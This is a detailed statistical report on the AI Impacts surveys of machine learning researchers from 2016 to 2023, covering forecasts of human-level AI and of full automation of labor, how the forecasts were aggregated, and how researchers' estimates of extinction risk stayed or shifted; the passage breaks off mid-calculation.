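# Extinction-risk estimates in the AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2023

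## What did the surveys ask, and of whom?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys of machine learning researchers run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The researchers estimate when AI will match human performance across all work, and how good or bad the long-run consequences will be for humanity. Part of the questionnaire asks for the probability that the outcome will be as bad as human extinction. *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and other newspapers and magazines cited the answers during the public debate about AI in 2023.

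AI Impacts has published results for 2016, 2022 and 2023. It also ran a round in 2024, but had not yet published the results when Katja Grace, the lead researcher, wrote its *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

### Organisers and funders

Grace has led every round. In 2016 Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts worked with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who were at Yale University and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on large-scale risks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges support from the Future of Humanity Institute, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

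Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the 2022 round. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had encouraged the project, but FTX went bankrupt and the expected money never came, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 round, which Grace ran with six co-authors.

Several of these funders have long been concerned about catastrophic risk from AI, so a sceptic may wonder whether the survey is biased towards their views. Grace answers in the FAQ that money for such work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it goes to paying respondents so that a broader group takes part. The 2023 team also registered its analysis plan in advance. The main questions have kept their 2016 wording, so nobody could have reworded them between rounds to produce a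 trend.

### Why the questions stay the same

Grace (2022) writes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the second survey was as close to the first as was practical, apart from a couple of additions. This was because researchers in the first survey gave very different dates for human-level AI depending on how the question was phrased, even when the versions were logically equivalent. If the wording changes between two surveys, nobody can tell this kind of framing effect from a change of opinion.

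In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up to the 2016 survey but changed many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI. Because of these changes, AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable with its own.

AI Impacts updated some descriptions of individual AI tasks between ESPAI rounds, added questions in 2022 and 2023, and changed the order and flow of the questionnaire in 2023. Even where the wording stayed the same, a researcher who read "high-level machine intelligence" in 2016 may have pictured something quite different from one who read it in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT.

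### The three rounds

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 11 to 24 October |
| Venues (year of publication) | NIPS, ICML (2015) | NeurIPS, ICML (2021) | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR (2022) |
| Researchers invited | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 20,066, of whom 18,459 had working addresses |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
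| Payment | $250 to every tenth respondent | none mentioned | $50 or equivalent |

Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences, so AI Impacts used conference publications to decide who counted as an expert. Before 2023 it used NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML, two of the most prestigious conferences. In 2023 it added ICLR, which is equally prestigious; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

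The teams wrote to authors individually. In 2022 they invited a random half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors because another group was surveying the rest. In 2023 they tried to reach everyone, and found email addresses for 92% of the roughly 21,800 names they collected. That year's 15% response rate is the share of people with working addresses who answered at least one question. Of those who did, 95% finished the survey.

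Payment varied more than any other part of the procedure. The first survey offered $250 to every tenth person, an average of $25 each, according to the questionnaire's closing page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. In 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team began with an experiment, offering $50 to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those in the unpaid group.

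The respondents were active researchers, many of them early in their careers. In 2016, the median respondent had spent six years in the field. In 2023, the median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI. Of the 2016 respondents, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. They know the technology well, but nobody selected them for skill at forecasting. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2023 survey, and warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to what will happen.

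The ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each round questions a new sample of people instead of following the same people over time. A shift between rounds can therefore come from researchers changing their minds or from different researchers answering. The samples overlap slightly because in 2022 AI Impacts also wrote to people who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and asked them the same questions again, to compare their answers over time.

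### Two definitions of human-level AI

The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways. The first is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Machines that could do the work would therefore count as HLMI even in a country that banned their use.

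This definition is stricter than the one in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues started from that definition and deliberately made it more demanding by requiring machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than humans. Read literally, the definition would exclude a system that outperformed every lawyer and programmer if a human plumber were still cheaper.

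The second term is full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were again told to think of feasibility.

Respondents in all three rounds put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two definitions look almost equivalent. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation, or nearly every one. The questions do differ in what comes before them. Before the HLMI question, respondents are asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question has no such instruction, but before answering it, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons,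 retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated.

Each respondent answers one of these two questions, in one of two formats. Half give the number of years by which they think the event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half give the chance that it will have happened within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL, or within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. The 40 was a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire that was kept in later rounds for consistency. In both formats, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

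The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a standard family of curves called the gamma distribution. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to the event happening by year *t*, the aggregate forecast for *n* respondents is the average of all the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%. It may differ from the date the middle respondent would give, because people who are confident of a very early or very late arrival pull the average curve towards them.

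### Four questions about catastrophe

The oldest of the risk questions, here called the value question, begins by asking respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then say how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be in the long run, by dividing 100% among five outcomes:

- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
- on balance good
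- more or less neutral, the middle option
- on balance bad
- "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"

The 5% figure this report discusses is the median answer for the last of these. The words in brackets are only an example, so a respondent could have had another disaster in mind. To find out what people meant, AI Impacts added more direct questions, two in 2022 and one in 2023. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause or period they specify.

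| Question | Distinguishing words | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value question | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | included | 559 answers | 2,704 answers |
| General extinction question | "future AI advances" | – | 149 answers | 1,321 answers |
| Loss-of-control question | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | – | 162 answers | 661 answers |
| 100-year question | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | – | – | 655 answers |

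Only the value question appears in all three rounds, so it is the only one that can be used to track answers since 2016. The general extinction and loss-of-control questions can be compared between 2022 and 2023, and the 100-year question was new in 2023.

Only the value question asks respondents to suppose that HLMI arrives, so someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist could reasonably give lower numbers on the other three. The loss-of-control and 100-year questions each describe a special case of the general extinction question, so a consistent person could not give either a higher probability than the general one. However, different people answer each version, so the group results need not follow that order.

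None of the four questions isolates literal extinction. Grace explains in the FAQ that the phrase about disempowerment is meant to include futures in which some people survive but humanity has in effect permanently lost power, so nobody can tell how much of a given estimate refers to everyone dying. Grace suspects the share may be low, since some respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments.

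### Why some questions have few answers

In 2022, 149 of 738 respondents answered the general extinction question. Most respondents never saw it, so the low count in the table above doesn't mean that most people skipped the question.

The survey software sends each person down a random path through the questionnaire so that the survey can cover many topics in about 15 minutes. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2022 AI Impacts gave each person in a subset of participants one of the two versions of the extinction question. In 2023 it assigned one of three versions to everyone who got that far. About half received the general question, and about a quarter received each of the others. The three groups total 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents. Everyone that year was also given the value question and had to answer it before continuing.

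People in the 2023 survey rarely skipped questions they saw. They answered 96% of them on average, excluding demographic items, written comments and follow-up questions. The question they skipped most often was about when machines could replace AI researchers, and 90% of those who saw it answered.

Because respondents are assigned to versions at random, each group should resemble the respondents as a whole. But the average from a small group is still imprecise. The usual measure of an average's precision is its standard error, the spread of the individual answers (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of the number of people. With the spreads that Grace and colleagues report for the general extinction question, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for the 149 answers of 2022 and about 0.6 points for the 1,321 answers of 2023. Sampling error in the 2022 figure could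 easily hide a modest real change between those two years. Random assignment also cannot correct for a skewed pool of respondents. If worried researchers were more likely to take the survey, they would be overrepresented in every group.

### The puzzle

AI Impacts summarises the risk answers with a median and a mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. The mean is the ordinary average, which a few very high answers can raise. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. If the highest answer is 90% instead of 50%, the mean rises to 21.2% but the median stays at 5%.

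Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the aggregate forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both surveys, as it had been in 2016.

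## How much earlier did researchers come to expect human-level AI?

AI Impacts calculated the 2023 survey's aggregate dates, 2047 and 2116, from the years and probabilities that individual respondents gave. Some of the choices it made in that calculation can move a date by decades.

### From three answers to a date

In the 2023 survey, researchers who got the HLMI question in the format that asks for years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance that HLMI exists, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists these medians in a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published.

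Counted from 2023, the answers are three points: 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. The analysts need a probability for every other year as well, so they fit a gamma curve to the points. After t years, the height of the curve is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

The shape, k, controls how the curve bends. The scale, θ, stretches it over a longer or shorter period. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the stated probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, by making this sum as small as possible:

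(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

For the invented researcher, the best fit has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. The curve gives a probability of 9% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and just under 90% by 2073. The match is close but not exact, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. The curve also gives probabilities the researcher never stated, such as 70% by 2053 and 82% by 2063.

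A second, more sceptical respondent might give a 4% chance by 2043 and a 20% chance by 2063. The average of the two researchers' curves is then 27% in 2043 and 51% in 2063, so their aggregate 50% date is just before 2063, about twenty years later than the first researcher's own. The 2047 forecast comes from the same calculation with 1,714 respondents.

The analysts average probabilities instead of years because some people answer "never". In 2023 the team entered such answers as 100 million years. According to Adamczewski, the median answer for when full automation of labor (FAOL) would reach a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000. When the analysts average probabilities, someone who answers "never" counts as 0% for every year.

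### The dates in all three surveys

Grace and colleagues published the dates side by side in 2025, in the journal version of their paper:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| People answering about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
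| People answering about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 respondent counts include people whose answers the later rounds would have removed as invalid. The paper's main text gives the 2016 survey's forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) as 2136 instead of 2138, a difference too small to matter here.

The 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year in the six years from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. The FAOL date moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, so by 2023 it was 22 years earlier than in 2016. Part of that swing may be noise, because the first two FAOL dates come from small groups estimating something more than a century away.

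Although the 50% dates for both HLMI and FAOL were earlier in 2023 than in 2016, the 10% dates were slightly later. For HLMI, the gap between the 10% and 50% dates shrank from 36 years to 20. The 2016 researchers, taken together, had given more probability to both very early and very late arrival. Their 10% date of 2025 has now passed without HLMI, an outcome they had collectively given a 90% chance.

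Some articles give the 2022 date as 2059, the figure AI Impacts first published, based on an aggregate wait of 36.6 years. The team later made small changes to its code and cleaned the data more carefully, which moved the date to 2060, as Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote. The 13-year fall uses the revised date.

Forecasts given as a number of years can also be confusing, because the number shrinks as time passes even if the expected date stays the same. When the 2022 results came out, Grace wrote that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, falling from 45 years to 37. About six of those eight years were due to the passage of time, since a researcher who expected HLMI in 2061 would have said 45 years in 2016 and 39 years in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast fell from 37 years to 24, and the passage of time accounts for only a little over one year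 of that 13-year drop.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give years. In the fixed-years framing, they give probabilities. Each respondent sees only one framing throughout the survey.

The two framings ought to produce roughly the same curve, but people who fill in probabilities consistently end up with later dates:

| Wait until a 50% chance of HLMI | 2022 | 2023 |
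|---|---|---|
| Respondents fill in years | 29 years | 17 years |
| Respondents fill in probabilities | 46 years | 34 years |
| Both groups combined | 37 years | 24 years |

In each survey, the two framings give dates 17 years apart, which is more than the headline date moved between 2022 and 2023. If AI Impacts had used only one framing in 2023, its headline date would have been about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the framing. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

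Under both framings, though, the expected wait fell by 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Even the longer of the two 2023 waits, 34 years, is shorter than the combined wait in 2022. The framing effect seems to have been about equally strong in both surveys, so it cannot have caused the fall.

### Could the fall be chance?

Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who filled in years. They used Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after removing the highest and lowest answers from each, so a few answers of "never" cannot determine the result. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups held the same views.

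| Milestone | Wait shorter in 2023 by | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 | 0.0001 |
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 | 0.005 |
| AI researcher fully automatable | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 | 0.007 |
| Surgeon fully automatable | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 | 0.04 |
| Retail salesperson fully automatable | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 | 0.006 |
| Truck driver fully automatable | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 | 0.91 |

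Because these figures are waits, a little over one year of each difference is again due to time passing. The differences for HLMI, FAOL and AI researchers are large enough to remain after subtracting that time. Those for surgeons and salespeople are less certain, because the lower ends of their intervals are at or below one year. Researchers moved their forecast for the automation of their own job about two decades earlier and barely changed their forecast for truck driving.

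The test cannot rule out that the 2023 survey reached a different kind of researcher, since AI Impacts had added four publication venues. Grace and colleagues therefore compared authors from the two original conferences with authors who had published only in the new venues. The two groups' 50% dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL, far too little to explain why the overall dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier.

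### Single tasks moved much less

Besides the two broad questions, the 2023 survey asked about 39 specific tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous mathematics problem. Each respondent was given four of them, so each task received about 250 estimates. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, get AI to do it within a year.

Of these tasks, 32 had also been in the 2022 survey. The 50% date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier. Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.0 years and a standard error of 0.18. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 32 gives a standard error of about 0.35 instead, but the average shift is well above zero with either figure.

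In the same kind of test as above, only 7 of the 32 tasks had changes with p-values below 0.05, all towards an earlier date. Chance alone would produce one or two. The largest of the seven changes was for writing a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, which researchers expected about six years sooner. AI Impacts noted when announcing the results that the expected wait for this task had more than halved, with the forecast now around 2030. The forecast for proving publishable mathematical theorems did not change.

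Between 2016 and 2023, however, researchers' forecasts moved to later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts could compare. Some of this shift is unavoidable if forecasts are too optimistic, because when a task expected by 2022 has not been achieved by then, any new forecast must give a later date.

The task forecasts moved by an average of one year, compared with 13 or 48 years, but most of the tasks were less than ten years away to begin with, so they had less room to move. Even so, the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, which is hard to explain by adding up the changes in the tasks. Researchers seem to have revised their view of how far AI that can do many particular things is from AI that can do everything.

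### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

The FAOL date was 77 years later than the HLMI date in 2016, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. Besides the differences in how the two questions are introduced, they offer two guesses from testing questions on people. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also take full automation to mean that employers have replaced their workers, although they were told to consider only whether automation was feasible.

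A third set of questions gives a date close to the HLMI one. AI Impacts asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would take 20 years to cover all of it at the same speed. In 2023 the median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is only a rough check because it covers separate research areas instead of AI as a whole, and it assumes constant speed, although 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

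The gap between the HLMI date (2047) and the FAOL date (2116) makes it easy to quote the survey selectively. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so readers of this literature will seldom have seen the FAOL date.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski rewrote the analysis of the 2023 timing data from scratch and changed four things.

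- **Range of opinion.** AI Impacts had drawn a random selection of individual curves behind the average. Adamczewski shades the area that contains the middle half of them.
- **One date.** Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and pools the answers, giving each wording equal weight.
- **Median instead of mean.** For each year, Adamczewski ranks everyone's probabilities and takes the middle one.
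- **Flexible curves.** Adamczewski replaces the gamma curve with one that passes through all three of a respondent's points.

The results look quite different from the published ones:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

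The year 2843 is so late because it comes from averaging divided opinions. For the years around 2100, many respondents' curves put FAOL close to 0% and many others put it close to 100%. The average stays between these extremes until the sceptics' curves rise, which takes centuries. The median starts lower than the average, because only a minority gives high probabilities in the early years, but it climbs faster once a majority does.

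Neither method is clearly right. The mean changes little when a low answer becomes more extreme. If two people answer 10% and 1%, their mean is 5.5%. If the second person instead answers 0.1%, a tenth of the original probability, the mean falls only to 5.05%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 3.2% and 1.0%, but that fails here because a single curve at zero would make the result zero. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions.

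Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones hardly changes the aggregate, even though some of the original fits are poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the gamma curve turned into 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. The aggregate probably changes so little because most of the other fits were acceptable.

Adamczewski used only the 2023 answers, so there is no pooled 2022 date to compare with 2073, and the reanalysis does not directly test whether the dates fell. They very probably did. When Adamczewski analyzes HLMI and FAOL separately, the new method gives 50% dates very similar to the published ones. Yuen's test, which compares people's answers to the 50% question and does not depend on an average of fitted curves, also shows a large drop. The size of the fall is less certain, because a pooled figure would probably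 lie between 13 and 48 years.

Adamczewski mainly advises people to stop quoting a single year. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. With disagreement that wide, a 13-year shift in the aggregate forecast is small compared with the difference between two randomly chosen respondents' forecasts.

### The longest task forecasts

Researchers in 2023 expected most of the 39 tasks within ten years. For building a payment-processing website from scratch, they gave at least a 50% chance by 2028. Grace and colleagues list six tasks with a longer wait:

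| Task | Wait until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 years |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 12 years |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 years |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | 19 years |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 years |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 years |

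The two mathematics tasks are strictly worded. The first requires an AI to solve an open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". The second requires it to produce publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", including coming up with the theorems itself.

On the 27-year forecast, AI would solve the open problem in about 2050, three years after the HLMI forecast's date for machines that outperform human workers at every task, including mathematics. Different groups answered the two questions, and three years is a small difference between forecasts this uncertain, but one would still expect a single task to come before the whole set.

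## Did the estimates of extinction risk really stay the same?

The median answer to the value question stayed at 5%, but the mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 and fell back to 9% in 2023. The median and mean hardly changed on the two extinction questions asked in both 2022 and 2023.

### The results side by side

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
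| Value question | 2016 | 355 | 5% | 9% | – |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General extinction question | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| Loss-of-control question | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year question | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |

The 2016 count comes from a chart in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) that has one column for each of 355 people. The paper on the 2016 survey gives 352 respondents in its main text and 406 in its supplement, so the total seems to depend on how the team treated unfinished questionnaires.

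A dash means AI Impacts has not reported the share. For the three extinction questions in 2023, Grace and colleagues give only a range, from 41.2% to 51.4%. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control question, because its median of 10% means that about half the group or more answered 10% or higher. The other two questions have medians of 5%, so fewer than half the respondents to each must have answered 10% or higher.

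In 2022 the value question and the general extinction question had similar means, 14% and 15.7%. In 2023 the means were 9% and 16.2%. The medians don't show this wider gap between the means, because they were 5% on both questions in both years.

### The other four outcomes

The answers to the value question must add up to 100%, so any probability that respondents take from one outcome must go to another.

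| Outcome | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The means for each year add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but the medians don't have to, because a different person can be in the middle for each outcome. In 2022 the medians add up to only 60%.

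The median probability of an "extremely good" future fell from 20% in Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 survey to 10% in both later rounds. The mean fell much less, from 27% to 24% and then 23%. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability of a terrible future did not change, but the mean rose by five points, more than the three-point fall in the mean for an extremely good future.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers shifted probability from "extremely bad" mainly to "on balance good" and "more or less neutral", whose means each rose by three points. The mean for "extremely good" fell by one point, so estimates moved towards the middle, and the combined mean for the two extremes fell from 38% to 32%.

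The mean probability of the two bad outcomes combined was 23% in 2016, 31% in 2022 and 27% in 2023. Researchers therefore gave bad outcomes more probability in 2023 than in 2016, although the mean for the worst outcome was the same in both years. The increase came from "on balance bad", whose mean rose in both later surveys.

### The spread of answers

A median of 5% is easy to misread as meaning that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against this reading and charts every respondent's answer for 2016 and 2022. In 2022 the answers to the value question were spread like this:

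| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents, 2022 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| Above 0% but below 10% | 27% |
| 10% or more, but below 50% | 39% |
| 50% or more | 9% |

In 2022, a quarter of the researchers saw no risk, and about 9% (about 50 of 559) gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 50% or more. In 2016, 3% had done so (about 11 of 355). Two groups with the same views would rarely differ that much by chance.

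This small group accounts for much of the rise in the mean. If 6% of respondents change their answer from 5% to 50%, the mean rises by 0.06 × 45, or 2.7 percentage points, which is more than half of the five-point increase. The median doesn't change as long as fewer than half of respondents give more than 5%.

For 2023 the published figures divide the answers at different points:

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents, 2023 |
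|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% |
| 5% or more, but below 10% | 20% |
| 10% or more, but below 25% | 28% |
| 25% or more | 10% |

AI Impacts has not reported what share of respondents gave 50% or more in 2023, but it was almost certainly below the 9% of 2022. If the share had stayed at 9%, the mean would have been about 8.5% even if everyone in each group had given the lowest answer that the group allows. The actual mean was 9.0%, so nearly everyone would have had to answer at the bottom of their range, which is much less likely than a fall in the share.

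The share answering exactly 0% in 2023 is also unreported. It can't have been more than 36%, because Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. AI Impacts accepts in its FAQ that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This makes no difference to the median and very little to the mean. If a quarter of respondents answered 1% when they meant almost nothing, the mean would be too high by a quarter of a percentage point.

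Many researchers gave substantial probabilities to both good and bad futures. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Answers to the extinction questions were more spread out. Grace and colleagues report the interquartile range, which is the gap between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. For the general extinction question it was 19 points in both 2022 and 2023, which would fit answers of 1% and 20%. For the loss-of-control question it was 29 points in both years. Answers can't be below 0%, so at least a quarter of those who got the loss-of-control question must have given 29% or more. On the value question in 2023, only a tenth gave 25% or more.

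### Why the median stayed at 5%

People asked for a small probability tend to pick a round number. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that almost nobody answers 7%, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half the respondents give 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%.

If 100 people represented the 2023 respondents to the value question, ordered from lowest answer to highest, the first 42 would give less than 5%. The next 20 would give at least 5% but less than 10%, most of them probably exactly 5%, and the last 38 would give 10% or more. The median would be halfway between the 50th and 51st answers, both well inside the group of 20. About eight people in that group would have to lower their answers to bring the median below 5%, and about twelve would have to raise theirs to bring it up to 10%.

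In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an estimate of 10% or more, so the median fell just below 10%. If another 2% of the 559 respondents, about a dozen people, had answered 10% or more, the median would have been about 10%. The published medians would then have been 5%, 10% and 5%, and researchers' estimates would not have looked unchanged. The means also rose and then fell, from 9% to 14% and back to 9%.

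In 2022, just under half of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%, so the median came close to doubling from 5% to 10%. In 2023 that share fell by ten percentage points, but the median stayed at 5% because the drop was too small to lower it.

One way to reduce the effect of rounding is to pretend that the people between 5% and 10% are spread evenly across that range. The median for 2023 is then

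5% + 5% × (57.8 − 50) / (57.8 − 37.8) ≈ 7%

where 57.8 and 37.8 are the percentages of respondents who gave at least 5% and at least 10%. The corresponding share giving at least 5% in 2022 is unreported, but it can't have been above 75%, because a quarter answered 0%. Any share from 60% to 75% gives an adjusted median between 9% and 10%. On this measure the typical estimate fell by two or three points between the surveys.

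The adjusted medians are probably too high, since someone whose real estimate is 4% may also round it to 5%. The "real" median of about 8% that thezvi suggests for the extinction questions has the same weakness. The direction of the change is more reliable than the level in either year, because people presumably rounded in much the same way both times.

The 2023 median was also 5% whether researchers worked in industry or academia, whether they had studied in Asia, North America or elsewhere, and whether they had thought more or less about the social impacts of AI. The groups' medians for "extremely good" varied from 10% to 15%.

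The agreement on 5% is also partly due to rounding. AI Impacts reports that 62% of researchers with at least 100 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 56% of those with at least 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field. Fewer than half of this last group gave 5% or more, so their median must have been below 5%. The first two groups have the same median as everyone else, even though their shares differ by six points.

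One figure in the 2023 paper conflicts with these medians. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But they also report a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% were above 10%. The 71% is probably the mistake. If it were right, this group and the 34% reported for people who had thought little would account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,020 respondents who gave at least 10%. That would leave almost none among the many who had thought about it a moderate amount.

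Other medians also stayed the same in all three surveys. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress. The median was 20% for a speed-up within two years and 80% for one within thirty years. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI was 10%. These are all round numbers, so the answers could have changed in similar ways without moving the medians.

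### The gap between 5% and 10%

The two extinction questions asked in 2022 had medians of 5% and 10%. Oddly, the narrower question, about loss of control, had the higher median. Grace suggested at the time that the difference might only reflect different people answering, since the middle answer in the ranking was close to the point where answers changed from 5% to 10%.

A rough calculation suggests that, with groups this small, either median could easily have been different. If 47% of all researchers would give at least 10% on the general extinction question, there is a little under a one-in-four chance that at least half of a random group of 149 would do so, which would put the median at about 10%. If 51.4% would give at least 10% on the loss-of-control question, as respondents did in 2023, there is about a one-in-three chance that fewer than half of a random group of 162 would do so, which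 would bring the median below 10%.

The loss-of-control question again had the higher median in 2023, when the groups were larger. Its mean was also higher in both years, by 4.8 points in 2022 and 3.2 points in 2023. So the difference between the questions is probably real, but much smaller than a doubling from 5% to 10% suggests.

### How large a change could the extinction questions detect?

The means of the extinction questions do not have the problem with round numbers, but the small groups of 2022 make them imprecise. The standard error of a change between two separate groups combines the standard errors of both. For the general extinction question, with 1.81 points in 2022 and 0.63 in 2023, it is

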